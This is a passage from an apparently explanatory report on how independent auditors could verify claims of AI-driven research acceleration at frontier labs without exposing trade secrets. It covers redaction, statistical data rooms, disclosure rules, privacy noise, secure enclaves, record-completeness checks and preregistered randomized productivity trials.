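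Training code and the scores of unreleased models are two important exceptions. Training code is the most sensitive record, but an auditor who only wants to know how fast research is going can often measure a method's effect without knowing how it works. In the Northgate example, the auditor would need to know that the old method took 100 units and the new one 50. The scores of unreleased models are among the most useful records, but Anthropic let METR publish a growth rate based partly on these scores.

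### Three reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason is commercial. A company that spends heavily to find a method loses the advantage of using it first if rivals can work it out from an audit.

A company may also want to avoid speeding up others because it thinks faster progress is dangerous, or because it doesn't want a hostile state to catch up. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but export controls on hardware can't stop algorithmic methods from spreading. A method that halves the compute needed for a model helps a lab short of chips about as much as doubling its supply would.

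These two reasons usually favour hiding the same facts. Anthropic's explanation to METR, that the information could help other AI developers, fits either. But the reasons differ in who could safely see the data. A company worried only about dangerous acceleration should be willing to show everything to a trusted government or evaluator, so a company that resists this probably has other concerns.

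Securities law gives companies a different kind of reason to withhold productivity data. A company about to list its shares has to be careful about what it tells the public outside its official sale documents, because a striking figure, such as an independent finding that its research has doubled in speed, could influence the price. METR published its report in the month Anthropic planned to list. But these rules exist to give investors the important facts on equal terms, so they are a poor argument for permanent secrecy. The restriction on talking to the public also ends some weeks after the sale. Anyone at the auditor who knows unpublished figures must not trade on them, and the contract should include this rule.

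McCandlish did not mention securities law when he defended the redactions.

### McCandlish's argument

Anthropic co-founder McCandlish gave a commercial reason and a safety reason for hiding "exactly what is driving the speedup". The safety reason starts from METR's own concern that AI research is accelerating. Publishing the causes would give other labs what he calls a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he calls this a trade-off and says that he thinks Anthropic made the right call but that the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

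This is a good argument for hiding a method that other labs haven't found. It is weaker for a method they already use, and an outsider can't tell which kind Anthropic redacted. It is also weaker for hiding the size of a gain than for hiding its cause, because a rival can't train a better model just from knowing that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Sizes become dangerous mainly when someone can combine them, as in the Northgate example. OpenAI published its perplexity series without the compute behind each point, so competitors can see the trend but can't calculate the improvement per unit of compute.

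Others argue that openness would slow the race. Planned Obsolescence discusses "total research transparency", the central mechanism in a plan by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree to regulate frontier AI together. Anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. If people disliked a method someone was using, they could discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

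At present, a lab that automates its research can keep the resulting methods and use them to pull further ahead, so its rivals have to automate too. Under a rule that let everyone use a new method at once, being first would be worth less, and labs would have less reason to spend heavily on it. In the short run, though, sharing could intensify competition, because labs that had fallen behind would catch up, and a slowdown is harder to agree on among ten strong labs than among three. Labs would also still want better models to sell.

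Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but concedes that it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China. It expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Openness weakens the incentive to race only if every major lab has to be open. If Anthropic alone had published the causes of its acceleration, its competitors would have learned its methods while keeping their own secrets, and every lab would still have had a reason to race. McCandlish's argument is therefore a reasonably good defence of one company's redactions, but it doesn't show that governments should let all companies keep the same things secret.

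### Secrecy as an excuse

A company can also call a finding secret because it is embarrassing. METR's agreement for the acceleration study made this possible, since Anthropic could remove any non-public information without having to show that disclosing it would help a competitor.

The public version of the August risk report left out an admission, quoted by Brinsa, that the acceleration might exceed two. No one could learn a training method from that admission, but it was relevant to whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, so the company had a reason to prefer the lower number. However, METR was able to publish a comparison of the two versions. So there is evidence that Anthropic's public wording was too reassuring, but not that the company used redactions to hide unwelcome conclusions.

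An auditor could test each proposed redaction by asking whether a skilled researcher at another lab would do anything differently after reading the passage. A description of a new way to grade practice answers would justify redaction, but a sentence saying that managers ignored a warning would not. For figures, the auditor should ask what the researcher could do by combining them with everything already public. The company knows best what would help a rival, but it also has the strongest reason to exaggerate, so someone else who has read the unredacted text should settle disputes.

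Even justified secrecy makes an audit worse. Planned Obsolescence describes how METR prepared the four-company report. METR had to show in advance that each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely tied to the risk under study, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, instead of asking for the blueprints.

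For months, only a very small group within METR could see and discuss all the answers. When METR was able to talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. Restricted access is likely to harm an acceleration study at least as much, because researchers disagree strongly about how to interpret the data, and a small group may never hear the best objection to its conclusion.

### Ranges, delays and indexed series

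Publishing ranges instead of exact values is the simplest compromise, but it matters a lot which number becomes a range. Suppose Northgate had published only ranges for effective compute, 1.5 to 2.2 in the third quarter and 3.5 to 5.5 in the fourth, and for training compute, 1.2 to 1.8 and then 1.5 to 2.2. A competitor could calculate only that efficiency was between 0.8 and 1.8 in the third quarter and between 1.6 and 3.7 in the fourth. Because these ranges overlap, the competitor couldn't tell whether efficiency had jumped. This protects the secret, but it also hides the acceleration from other readers.

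It would be better for the auditor to calculate with exact figures and publish only the result, as a range. A statement such as "Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 in the fourth quarter" would show the public that progress had sped up without revealing the company's compute or the training stage responsible. The auditor should fix the width and boundaries of the ranges before seeing the data. Otherwise the company could ask for a wider range whenever a result was awkward, and a competitor could narrow down the exact figure by comparing overlapping ranges from several reports.

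An indexed series sets the first value to 1 and reports later ones as multiples of it. Anthropic does this when it says its engineers merge eight times as much code as in earlier years. The multiple hides the amount of code but still shows how much it grew. Northgate's published figures were all indexed, and the competitor could still divide them and date the jump. Outsiders can also infer a lot from a single multiple, as Kwa did when he used the eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. Indexing therefore suits code, headcount and spending, where the absolute level is sensitive. It does less to protect efficiency data, where growth is the sensitive part, and publishing those figures once a year would hide more than indexing them every quarter.

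Delay works better because a secret loses value as other labs find the same method or a better one. A company could agree to release the redacted parts of a report after, say, 18 months, except for passages that an independent reviewer still considered dangerous. The agreement should set the release date, since a company that can extend the delay at will may never publish. The delay would also deal with the securities problem, which is short-lived.

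Late evidence is of limited use for decisions about current models. If research is moving at twice its old speed, a report published after a year describes models that are two years behind by the old standard. The report would mainly let other researchers check whether METR had weighed the hidden evidence sensibly, and METR would know from the start that they could. The conclusion and a rough range should still come out immediately.

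Full reports to the government would let officials act on the evidence while it is current. thezvi goes further than a confidential filing and urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. If officials kept a confidential report secret, the company would keep most of its commercial advantage. But storing several labs' secrets in one place would attract foreign spies, so the government would need strict physical and technical safeguards.

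The public would still have to trust someone, and officials might have reasons to stay quiet. A government that regards fast AI research as a national advantage may not want to announce that this research has become dangerous. A second group of experts could reduce this problem by reading the same unredacted report and publishing whether they agree with the auditor's conclusion and its range, without releasing any of the company's figures.

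## Secure data rooms and the model of the statistical agencies

Statistical agencies have let outsiders study confidential business records for decades. The US Census Bureau collects sales, payroll and production figures from individual firms, and economists analyse them in a secure data room. This is a controlled physical or digital place where approved people can work with confidential data but take out only results that have been checked.

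### One project at a research data center

An economist who wants to know whether factories that install robots hire fewer people needs the records of individual factories, because published statistics give only totals by industry. She can access these records at a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, one of a network of sites that the Census Bureau runs with partner institutions.

A researcher seeking Census Bureau data first talks to the data center's administrator, then writes a proposal. It must list the datasets she needs and explain how her work would benefit the Bureau, for example by uncovering errors in a survey. Reviewers consider the scientific merit, whether she needs non-public data, and the risk that her results would expose a firm. Approval covers only the project she described. The Bureau won't release results outside that scope and rarely agrees to widen it.

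Next, she must pass a background investigation and give her fingerprints to obtain "special sworn status", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*. If she then reveals confidential information, she faces the same penalties as a Census Bureau employee: up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) adds that her duty of confidentiality lasts for life.

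Inside the room, the researcher uses a terminal without a hard drive, which connects to Census Bureau servers elsewhere. She has no internet access and can't bring a laptop or a USB stick. She may keep her phone, but only to play music she has already downloaded. Browsing the records out of curiosity is illegal. Outside the room, she may not discuss unreleased results with anyone, including her co-authors.

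When a researcher has a result to publish, she submits it with a description of the sample behind it. Census Bureau staff check whether anyone could use the result to work out a fact about a particular firm. This check usually takes at least six weeks. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) apply the same check to notes, programs and qualitative summaries. She must also leave enough documentation for other approved researchers to reproduce her work.

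Firms have some reason to answer the Bureau honestly, because the law limits what anyone can do with their answers. The *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) quote a provision that makes the confidential reports immune from legal process and bars their use as evidence without the firm's consent. Researchers may use the data only to describe groups, and nobody may use them to make decisions about a particular firm.

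### The Five Safes

Agencies often sort these precautions under five headings called the Five Safes, which the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s.

| Heading | Question | Answer at a research data center |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | An approved proposal with a fixed scope |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Background checks, sworn status, yearly training |
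| Safe settings | Could someone remove data without permission? | Terminals with no storage or internet |
| Safe data | How much could the records themselves reveal? | Only the datasets the project needs |
| Safe outputs | Could a published result expose a firm? | Review before release |

An agency can relax one of these if it tightens the others. Anyone can download a public dataset, so the data have to be harmless. The records in a data room are highly sensitive, so the agency sets strict rules on people, settings and outputs.

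France's secure data access centre, the CASD, follows a similar model but lets researchers work from their own institution instead of travelling to a special room. They use a locked terminal called an SD-Box, which connects to the centre's servers but doesn't allow downloads. An auditor could use such terminals to consult a specialist in another city without sending any files.

### Checking a total with the p-percent rule

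Even a total can reveal one firm's figure. Suppose four firms spend $50 million, $30 million, $12 million and $8 million on robots, and an agency publishes the total of $100 million. The second-largest firm can subtract its own $30 million and conclude that the largest spent at most $70 million. The true figure is $50 million, so this estimate is 40% too high and not very useful. But if the four firms had spent $50 million, $45 million, $3 million and $2 million, the same subtraction would give $55 million, which is only 10% too high.

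The p-percent rule sets a minimum for this error. An agency may publish a total *X* only if

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ (*p*/100) × *x*₁

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions. In other words, what remains after removing the two largest firms must be at least *p* percent of the largest. If *p* is 15, the remainder in this example has to be at least 7.5. The first group leaves 20 and passes, while the second leaves 5 and fails.

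The rule focuses on the second-largest firm because that firm can best estimate the largest firm's figure. A simpler rule that only forbids totals in which one firm accounts for more than 90% can still allow a close estimate. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting such tables, two firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The total passes the simpler rule, but the second firm can estimate the first firm's figure to within 2%.

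Agencies also keep the value of *p* secret. The Census Bureau (1992) uses an example in which the total is 1,000, the two largest firms contribute 500 and 420, and the rest contribute 80. That 80 is 16% of the largest contribution, so the total just passes if *p* is 15. From the total alone, the second firm can conclude that its rival sold at most 1,000 − 420 = 580. If it also knows that *p* is 15, it can conclude that 1.15 times its rival's sales is at most 580, so its rival sold at most 504, very close to the true 500.

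The person checking a result must also consider everything the agency has already published. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, a sector produces 56,600, and two of its three parts produce 47,600 and 8,002. Hiding only the third figure doesn't protect it, because anyone can subtract the other two from the total and get 998. The agency must also hide a second figure or leave out the total.

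### Too few labs to hide among

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed combining assessments of individual AI companies into public assessments of the whole industry. This can work for a general conclusion about risk, but publishing industry totals would do little to protect each company's figures, because only four companies took part in METR's first exercise of this kind.

If four labs used 50, 30, 12 and 8 units of compute for experiments, their total of 100 would pass the p-percent rule. But the rule assumes that each lab knows only its own figure, and labs can roughly estimate one another's compute. If the second-largest lab knew the two smallest figures, it could calculate the largest exactly: 100 − 30 − 12 − 8 = 50. A lab that took part one year and dropped out the next would also risk exposing its figure, because others could compare the two totals.

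A report on a single lab has no other firms' data to aggregate. Many agencies refuse to publish any total based on fewer than three firms, and METR's study of Anthropic could not have been published under that rule. An industry average also would not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its own safety policy.

The Census Bureau can also promise firms that nobody will use their answers against them, but an acceleration audit is supposed to reach a conclusion about one company, and a government might act on that conclusion. A lab therefore has a stronger motive to slant its records than a factory filling in a census form, and the auditor has to check the records more carefully.

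### What random noise can hide

Agencies can also protect people by adding random noise to published results. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard for how much protection the noise gives. Take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record. A randomised calculation *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

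This means that changing one person's record can make any result at most *e*^ε times as likely. When ε is small, a reader learns almost nothing about that person from the result. A common method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is

*b* = Δ/ε

where Δ is the most that one person's record can change the true answer. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *b*, or about 1.4 times the scale.

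Differential privacy works well for large staff surveys. Suppose a lab asks 130 researchers how many times as productive AI makes them, limits answers to between 0 and 10, and publishes the average. One person can change the average by at most 10/130, or about 0.08. With ε set to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the lab might publish a true average of 4.0 as 3.9 or 4.1.

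With only 16 respondents, as in the Anthropic survey that METR criticised, the standard deviation would be about 0.88, so a true average of 4 could easily come out as 3 or 5. Yet people in small surveys most need protection, because colleagues may guess who gave an unusual answer. The better solution is to survey more people.

Each published result weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. After ten results with ε = 1, one person can change the probabilities by a factor of up to *e*^10, or about 22,000, so the limit gives almost no protection.

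Noise that hides one employee doesn't hide a fact about the whole company. If a new training method doubled the company's efficiency, the doubling would be just as visible after removing any one employee's record. The auditor could try to hide the whole company by treating all its data as one record. If the company's acceleration could be anywhere from 1 to 3, Δ would be 2, and with ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of about 2.8. A true value of 1.9 could then come out as −1 or 5. This follows from the definition of differential privacy, since a result that barely depends on the company's data can't reveal much about the company.

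### What carries over

A lab can't rely on aggregation or noise, but it can copy the vetting, the penalties, the room and the independent check of results.

The Census Bureau vets researchers itself, without seeking approval from the factories whose data they study. AI companies currently choose their own evaluators, which experts consider a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets reasonable criteria, such as expertise in frontier models and no equity in the company, but it would be better if someone other than the company applied them. The company could still object to a particular person for a stated reason, such as a pending job offer from a rival.

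The statistical agencies' criminal penalties are harder to copy without new legislation. A company can sue an auditor for breach of contract, but a small nonprofit could never pay for a leaked method worth billions of dollars. The threat of prison deters individuals even if their employer has little money. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime in the United States, although that law is aimed at deliberate theft rather than careless disclosure.

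The output checker's job changes more than the others in a lab audit. At a research data center, the checker stops results that reveal a fact about a particular firm. Every result of a lab audit reveals such a fact, so the checker has to decide which facts would help a rival. The checker should be independent of both the company and the auditor. They should also have a deadline, because the company could otherwise delay an unwelcome result by continuing to raise questions.

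### Sending code to the data

Northgate, the invented lab whose training method a competitor inferred from published figures, could have an independent operator run the servers for such a room and check the results. Northgate would load its compute logs, benchmark scores and staffing records onto the servers. It would give the auditor a description of every column and a fake dataset with the same layout. The auditor would write an analysis program, test it on the fake data and send it to the operator, who would run it on the real records.

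Similarly, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) lets health researchers in the United States either work in its research data center or use a remote system.

Running programs remotely wouldn't be enough for a first audit, because the auditor would get results only for the questions they had already thought to ask. The auditor should therefore start in the data room, working with the raw records and the staff who produced them. Once the auditor understands the data, rerunning the same program every quarter would take little work.

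Northgate also shouldn't see the auditor's program too early. If it knew that the auditor would count only compute labelled "final training run", it could relabel some of its jobs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect, which can create a *mutual privacy problem*, where each side needs information that the other wants to withhold. They compare this to the Volkswagen case, in which cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and kept the exhaust clean only during the test.

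Existing proposals mostly protect the company. Bucknall and colleagues describe one in which auditors can run many kinds of analysis on a private model, but the owner has to read and approve all their code. They suggest a trusted intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, though they expect companies to be reluctant to give up control. Northgate's operator could play this role. It would check the auditors' program for attempts to copy out secrets, and Northgate would see the program only after handing over its records.

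Auditors can miss things when they keep their methods secret from the company. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read the final report of an early audit and realised they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the approach. In an acceleration audit, the auditor could discuss the questions openly with Northgate's researchers and keep only the exact tests and samples private.

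### Answers limited to a range or a yes or no

The operator could release only a range or the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Did efficiency grow at least 1.5 times as fast as in the year before?" Research data centers similarly offer a faster review to researchers who want to release only the sign of an effect and whether it is statistically significant.

A series of yes-or-no answers can still reveal an exact number. If readers know that Northgate's growth factor lies between 1 and 5, the first answer can show whether it is above 3, and each later answer can halve the remaining range. Eight answers are enough to locate it within 0.02. The Census Bureau tracks everything a project releases, so researchers can't avoid a stricter review by splitting a large request into small ones. Northgate's operator should likewise log every program and answer, and check each new answer against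 all earlier ones, including those from previous audits.

A bare "yes" from a secure data room is also difficult to criticise because it is very opaque. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

Publishing the auditor's program after the audit would help outsiders check the audit. Analysis code usually contains fewer secrets than the data, and research data centers can clear programs in about a week. Outside researchers could see how the auditor modelled the difficulty of benchmark tasks. METR's estimate for Anthropic was very sensitive to this assumption. A critic could change the assumption and ask the operator to rerun the program, and the operator would release the new range. Critics could have used this system to test METR's conclusions against the evidence Anthropic redacted without seeing it. The operator would have to ration these requests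 because each rerun reveals a little more about the data.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Both sides would need to trust the operator less if they used a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware also signs a statement of exactly which program ran. Northgate and the auditor could each load their confidential material and receive only the result they had agreed on.

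Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 proof of concept that used an enclave to evaluate an AI model. The setup could only run benchmarks, and it required revealing the model's architecture, though not its weights, to the evaluator. These are serious limits for testing frontier models. An acceleration audit may be easier to start with, because adding up compute logs takes far less computing power than running a large model and doesn't reveal how the model works.

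Later, an auditor could use enclaves to run its own test problems on unreleased models, instead of relying, as METR did, on the company's scores. An auditor who sends test problems through a company's ordinary interface can't be sure that the company won't record them and train on them. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested an OpenAI model on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private set. The auditor would also need to know that the model in the enclave is the same one in the company's records. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design.

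A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Northgate could use one to prove that its efficiency had at least doubled according to a fixed set of records. Such proofs are still too slow for routine use with large language models, since proving a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters can take around 15 minutes, but calculating a growth rate is a much smaller task. However, the proof covers only the arithmetic, so Northgate could enter a false compute figure and still produce a valid proof of a false growth rate.

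### The auditor's own security

An auditor can also leak secrets through careless conversation or poorly protected computers. METR has published the precautions it had in place in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output. They refer to the model by a random animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

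The policy also covers less obvious leaks. The screen outside a conference room can show a meeting's title, and an employee's forecasts on a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge. Saying "we don't have access to that model" is also risky, because later declining to say the same about another model suggests that METR has access to it.

METR restricts most logins to approved devices, monitors its systems for unusual behaviour, and consults outside security experts. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed at a given date. The more demanding Type II also covers whether the controls work over a period of months.

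These precautions didn't prevent every mistake. The attackers who probed METR's systems in May 2026 tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR (2026) says it had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, but METR treated it as a near miss and spent more on security.

With a data room, the auditor wouldn't have to store the most sensitive records. Someone who broke into the auditor's systems might find draft reports and notes, but not the compute logs. The data room's operator would become the more attractive target, so it should keep each lab's records on separate servers, preferably in the lab's own building.

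### Checking that the records are complete

An auditor can analyse every record in a secure data room correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because the company left some out. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, so it couldn't search them for missing files. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its 2025 assurance checklist, so others couldn't check them for errors. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack noticed the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts, but an auditor can't count on noticing such gaps.

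The Census Bureau has an easier task than a lab's auditor. The law requires businesses to answer its economic census, and it can compare their answers with the tax data it receives. The auditor has to find other ways to detect altered and missing records.

Altered records are the easier problem. Every night, Northgate could run its logs through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different string. Northgate would send only the string to the operator, so the operator would learn nothing about the contents. If the auditor later computes the same string from the logs in the data room, Northgate hasn't changed them since that night. The logs could still have been wrong from the start, so the auditor should also interview the people who made them.

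To find missing records, the auditor needs a second list that the company didn't prepare for the audit. For example, the software that assigns jobs to chips keeps a list of training runs. The auditor can draw a random sample from that list and look for each run in the data room. If 5% of the runs are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them.

Random sampling works badly when one large run matters more than all the others. If Northgate had hidden a single run out of 1,000, a sample of 60 would have only a 6% chance of finding it, even if that run had used a third of the year's compute. The auditor should therefore check every large run and sample only the small ones. Northgate might also own a cluster that doesn't appear on the list. The auditor can rule that out by comparing the total computing time in the records with chip purchases,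 cloud bills and electricity use, which other companies also have records of.

Omitted records can make acceleration look larger or smaller than it was, depending on which year they come from. A lab that starts depositing hashes now can protect its future records, but an auditor also needs data from before the acceleration began. Nobody outside the lab has hashes for those years, so the auditor would have to check the old records against backups and suppliers' invoices from the time.

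## Experiments in which the auditor controls the randomization

Even complete and accurate records describe only what happened. They can show that a team used AI agents all autumn and finished 40 experiments, but not how many it would have finished without the agents. This is why Kwa and Rush of METR could draw different conclusions from the same count of Anthropic's merged code.

An experiment that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI puts hard tasks and fast workers in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Any difference in average time then comes from either AI or chance, and a statistician can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. A company's ordinary logs don't allow this comparison, because staff give AI the tasks they expect it to do well.

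### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and earned $150 an hour for taking part.

Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

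The researchers fixed the tasks before the coin flip so that AI could not inflate the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into three. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or numbers of code changes, and had found gains of 14% to 51%. The trial measured time instead:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers had forecast that AI would reduce task time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. The study found that AI increased task time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

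To find out why, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. They did not claim that AI slows down programmers in general, since these programmers knew their code extremely well and their projects had high standards. The trial relied on programmers to report their own working time, though this is much easier to report than how long a task would have taken under the other condition.

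### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the method a promising way to get early warning that AI was automating AI research. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the trial's data were unreliable, mainly because more developers than before refused to work without AI.

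The second trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time when they could use AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers 4% less (−15% to +9%). These estimates correspond to working about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include zero.

The people most enthusiastic about AI tended not to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers who did said they left some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, which is about three times as fast. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial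 measures a speed-up of 1.11 times.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, and had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable".

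*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits the idea that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most, but no reanalysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and estimates that current coding uplift is a factor of 2, based partly on Anthropic's staff survey. His estimate is also for later models than those in the trial.

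A frontier lab could reduce this problem because it controls the work. The auditor could draw tasks at random from the lab's list instead of asking staff which ones to submit. Some people would still refuse to take part, but the auditor would know how many and what they were working on.

### How a company could steer its own study

A lab could run such an experiment without an auditor, and some of the results might be useful. But the lab would have to make many choices that affect what it finds.

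| Choice | How it could raise the measured speed-up | Rule to set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Invite the heaviest users of AI | Draw names at random from the research staff |
| Tasks | Choose short, self-contained coding jobs | Sample from real work, including planning and analysis |
| Outcome | Count lines of code | Measure the time until a reviewer accepts the work |
| Exclusions | Drop tasks on which the agents failed | Count every assigned task |
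| Stopping date | Check the results often and stop at a good moment | Fix the number of tasks |
| Publication | Run several studies and release the best | Register every study and agree on a release date |

A lab that wanted a low figure could do the opposite in most of these cases.

The choice of task alone can make a large difference to the result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub's coding assistant in which programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues cite its result as a 56% speed-up, but object that the task is unlike most programming and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

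The stopping date matters because results fluctuate as they come in. If AI has no effect, a company that tests once at the usual 5% threshold has a one in 20 chance of wrongly finding one. If the company tests after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as a result crosses the threshold, that chance rises to about one in seven.

### An auditor-controlled study at Northgate

The auditor and Northgate, the invented lab from the earlier examples, would start by writing a protocol that sets the rules in the table and defines "without AI." Becker and colleagues banned AI autocomplete on the no-AI tasks but allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background. Northgate would have to decide, for instance, whether someone working without AI could still have an agent watch a training run overnight.

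They would then submit the protocol to a registry that records the date. This is *preregistration*, which fixes a study's questions, outcomes and analysis before anyone sees the data. If the protocol mentions an unreleased model or a secret method, they could keep it confidential by submitting only the file's hash. They should first add a long random string to the file, because a competitor could otherwise guess the contents and check each guess against the hash. Once the details are no longer sensitive, they publish the file, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

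Sealing makes it easier for Northgate to cheat by lodging ten protocols, each with a different outcome measure, and later opening the one that gave the best result. The registry should therefore list every study publicly by number, accept only one protocol for each, and show which protocols the company never opened.

Next comes the randomization. A computer generates random assignments from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same assignments. Someone who could choose the seed freely could try thousands of them until one happened to put the easy tasks in the AI group. To prevent this, both sides contribute to it:

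1. The auditor and Northgate each pick a long random number in private and publish its hash.
2. Northgate gives its number to the auditor, who checks it against the hash.
3. The auditor combines the two numbers into the seed and keeps it secret during the study.
4. At the end, the auditor reveals its own number, and Northgate recomputes every assignment.

Neither side can control the seed, because each committed to a number before seeing the other's. If one side refuses to reveal its number, the published report should name that side. The seed has to stay secret because new tasks arrive throughout the study. A researcher who knew that she would have to do her next task without AI could save a tedious job for later.

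During the study, a researcher registers each task with the auditor's server and forecasts how long it will take. The server then assigns the task to "AI" or "no AI", after which it counts even if she abandons it. The protocol should specify how to score the time for abandoned tasks, since the time spent before giving up is not a completion time.

The auditor can check compliance with Northgate's access logs, which record every request to the company's models. The logs won't show use of a competitor's chatbot, so the auditor should also record screens for a sample of the tasks. A task on which someone broke the rules should stay in its original group. People are most tempted to cheat where AI would help most, so removing those tasks would bring back the selection problem that METR had. Keeping them distorts the result less. If AI cuts the average time from two hours to one, and people secretly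 use it on a tenth of the no-AI tasks, the no-AI average falls to 1.9 hours and the measured speed-up is 1.9 instead of 2.

Before any real results arrive, the auditor writes the analysis program and tests it on dummy data. If the fake task times include a 20% speed-up, the program should estimate about 20%, and if they include none, it should usually detect none. The auditor also lodges the hash of this program, so any later change to the analysis would be visible and the auditor would have to explain it.

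Finally, the contract commits both sides to publish the result, whatever it is, by a set date. The publication should include the estimate, its interval, the number of tasks assigned and abandoned, and every departure from the protocol. Northgate could remove descriptions of sensitive tasks, but not the estimate, under the usual rules for releasing results from a secure data room.

### How many tasks the study needs

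Task times are very uneven. Most jobs might take an hour or two and a few take days, so statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the time. If the logarithm has a standard deviation *σ* of 0.8, about two thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. The number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *δ* is the logarithm of the speed-up the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real speed-up of this size four times out of five.

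To detect that people work 1.2 times as fast, *δ* is ln 1.2, or about 0.18:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × 0.8² / 0.18² ≈ 310

The study would need about 620 tasks, or 310 per group. At two hours each, 30 researchers could finish them in about a week. The protocol should define "20% speed-up" precisely, because if it means 20% less time, as in METR's figures, people work 1.25 times as fast and about 200 tasks per group are enough.

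The labs claim effects much larger than 20%. The study would need only about 21 tasks per group to detect a doubling of speed, but the result would be very imprecise. An estimate of 2 would have a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 3.2, compared with about 1.8 to 2.3 with 310 tasks per group. An auditor who wants to know whether a lab is near a threshold in its safety policy needs the larger study, and would still have to work out how uplift on these tasks affects the pace of progress.

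Good forecasts can make the study smaller. If the researchers' predictions explain half of the variation in the logarithm of task time, the auditor needs only about half as many tasks. This is one reason METR collected forecasts and used them in its analysis.

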